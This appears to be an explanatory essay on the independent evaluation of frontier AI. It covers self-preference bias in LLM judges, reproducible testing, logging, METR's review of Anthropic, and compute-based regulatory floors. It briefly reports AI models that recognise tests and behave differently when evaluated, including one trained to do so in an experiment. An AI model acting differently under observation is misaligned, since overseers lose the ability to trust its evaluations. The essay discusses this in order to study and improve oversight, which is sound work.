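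Anthropic has acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to assess AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Campbell (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company thinks other developers could produce the same index from their own data with outside validation. It is also hard to say whether a higher or lower number would serve Anthropic's interest, because a high figure advertises Claude's abilities but also gives regulators a reason to worry.

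Studies of self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers, give some idea of the possible bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even models whose answers the panel ranked near the bottom. The average difference was 1.22 positions (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

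A model may give itself higher marks than it gives other models because its answers are better, so comparing the two sets of marks is a poor way to measure bias towards its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that researchers who lack an independent measure of quality, such as human scores, can find bias where there is none. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each model's marks for its own answers with separate reference judgements of the same answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* uses the other models for comparison, which is reasonable unless they share the same mistakes.

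The bias also varies. On one set of questions, *UDA* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% too low to 90% too high compared with other judges' ratings. Li and colleagues found little favouritism when models judged whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. None of these studies measured who had led a piece of research, so they cannot show how far off Anthropic's index is.

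Some of the obvious remedies from medicine and accounting work poorly here:

- **Hiding the author's name.** This is a form of blinding. But knowledge of the author did not explain the bias in the medical study, and larger models in *UDA* favoured themselves more when the answers were anonymous than when they carried real names.
- **Giving the marker a fixed checklist.** *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persisted even then. It was stronger when the model recognised an answer as its own.
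- **Using a related model.** *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) compared models built on the same base model, Qwen, and found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings. Accountants likewise treat a colleague's work as a source of self-review.

A better approach is to mark answers with models from several companies and have experts check a random sample. If a model marks 100,000 answers and experts disagree with it on 20 of the 200 they check, the true rate of disagreement is probably between about 6% and 14%. The developer could then see whether the mistakes mostly favoured its product. This costs little compared with a drug trial, but it assumes that the experts mark reliably.

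### What is easier to check in AI

In some ways, AI should be easier to review than drugs or company accounts. A developer can give a second team an exact copy of a model to test with the same instructions. If that team gets a very different result, it can look for the cause in the tests. When two hospitals get different results from a drug, the patients may have differed, and an auditor cannot repeat a company's financial year.

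AI tests can also be easy to repeat. Li and colleagues published their software so others can run it on new models and new tests. Apollo ran its simulated research task 10,000 times with GPT-6 Astra, though it considered the result weak evidence. Thousands of runs reduce the effect of chance but can't fix a test that the model recognises or that measures the wrong thing.

A developer can also log every instruction to a model and everything the model does, whereas an investigator who wants to know what a Boeing manager said to an engineer must rely on memories and emails. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old records. Such logs are useful only if the developer keeps them and lets somebody else read them. Verma and colleagues note that AI companies often document their work poorly, and that documentation rules are vaguer and less strictly enforced than in healthcare.

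Evaluators may even be able to change a model's internal activity to see how it behaves outside tests, which an auditor cannot do with a finance director. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. But few outside evaluators have access to a model's internal workings, so the developer still decides whether anyone can use this method.

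### Biased judgement and weak measurement

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives two reasons to distrust a developer's own tests. The developer may not understand the risks well enough, and it has a commercial incentive to find them acceptable. An independent evaluator removes only the commercial incentive. A test that misses a danger because nobody thought to check for it will miss it whoever runs the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results reveal much about a model outside the specific settings of the test.

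METR's work at Anthropic produced a wide estimate that more independence would not have narrowed. The evaluators had months of access to internal data and interviewed staff. They concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. According to METR's own summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the evidence allowed several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

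Weak measurement leaves more room for bias, which is a reason to fund independent evaluators as well as better tests. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if progress doubles in speed. If the evidence supports any estimate from 1.3 to three times, the developer could settle on 1.6 and avoid the safeguards without contradicting the evidence. A range of 2.1 to 2.3 would rule that out. In the experiments with auditors, too, people's loyalties affected their judgement in cases where the rules gave no clear answer.

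An outsider can also point out weaknesses in the evidence that a developer may be slow to admit. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other problems. The review gave readers a reason to trust the conclusion less, though it did not show that Anthropic's judgement was biased.

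The reply is limited because weak evidence also leaves room for the evaluator's leanings. People who join safety organisations may be more worried about AI than average, and could settle on 2.5 as sincerely as a developer settles on 1.6. Readers could correct for this if they saw the evidence, but Anthropic removed much of what METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and say that the missing material mattered. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. A second evaluator with different leanings and access to the same material would help.

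Bank regulators partly compensated for weak measurement by setting a floor under capital requirements that applies whatever a bank's models predict. A government could similarly require strong security and monitoring for every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, even if the model passed all its tests. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and the rule would burden some harmless models, just as the floor burdens some safe banks. But the rule would still apply if a developer chose an easier test or a model detected that it was being tested.
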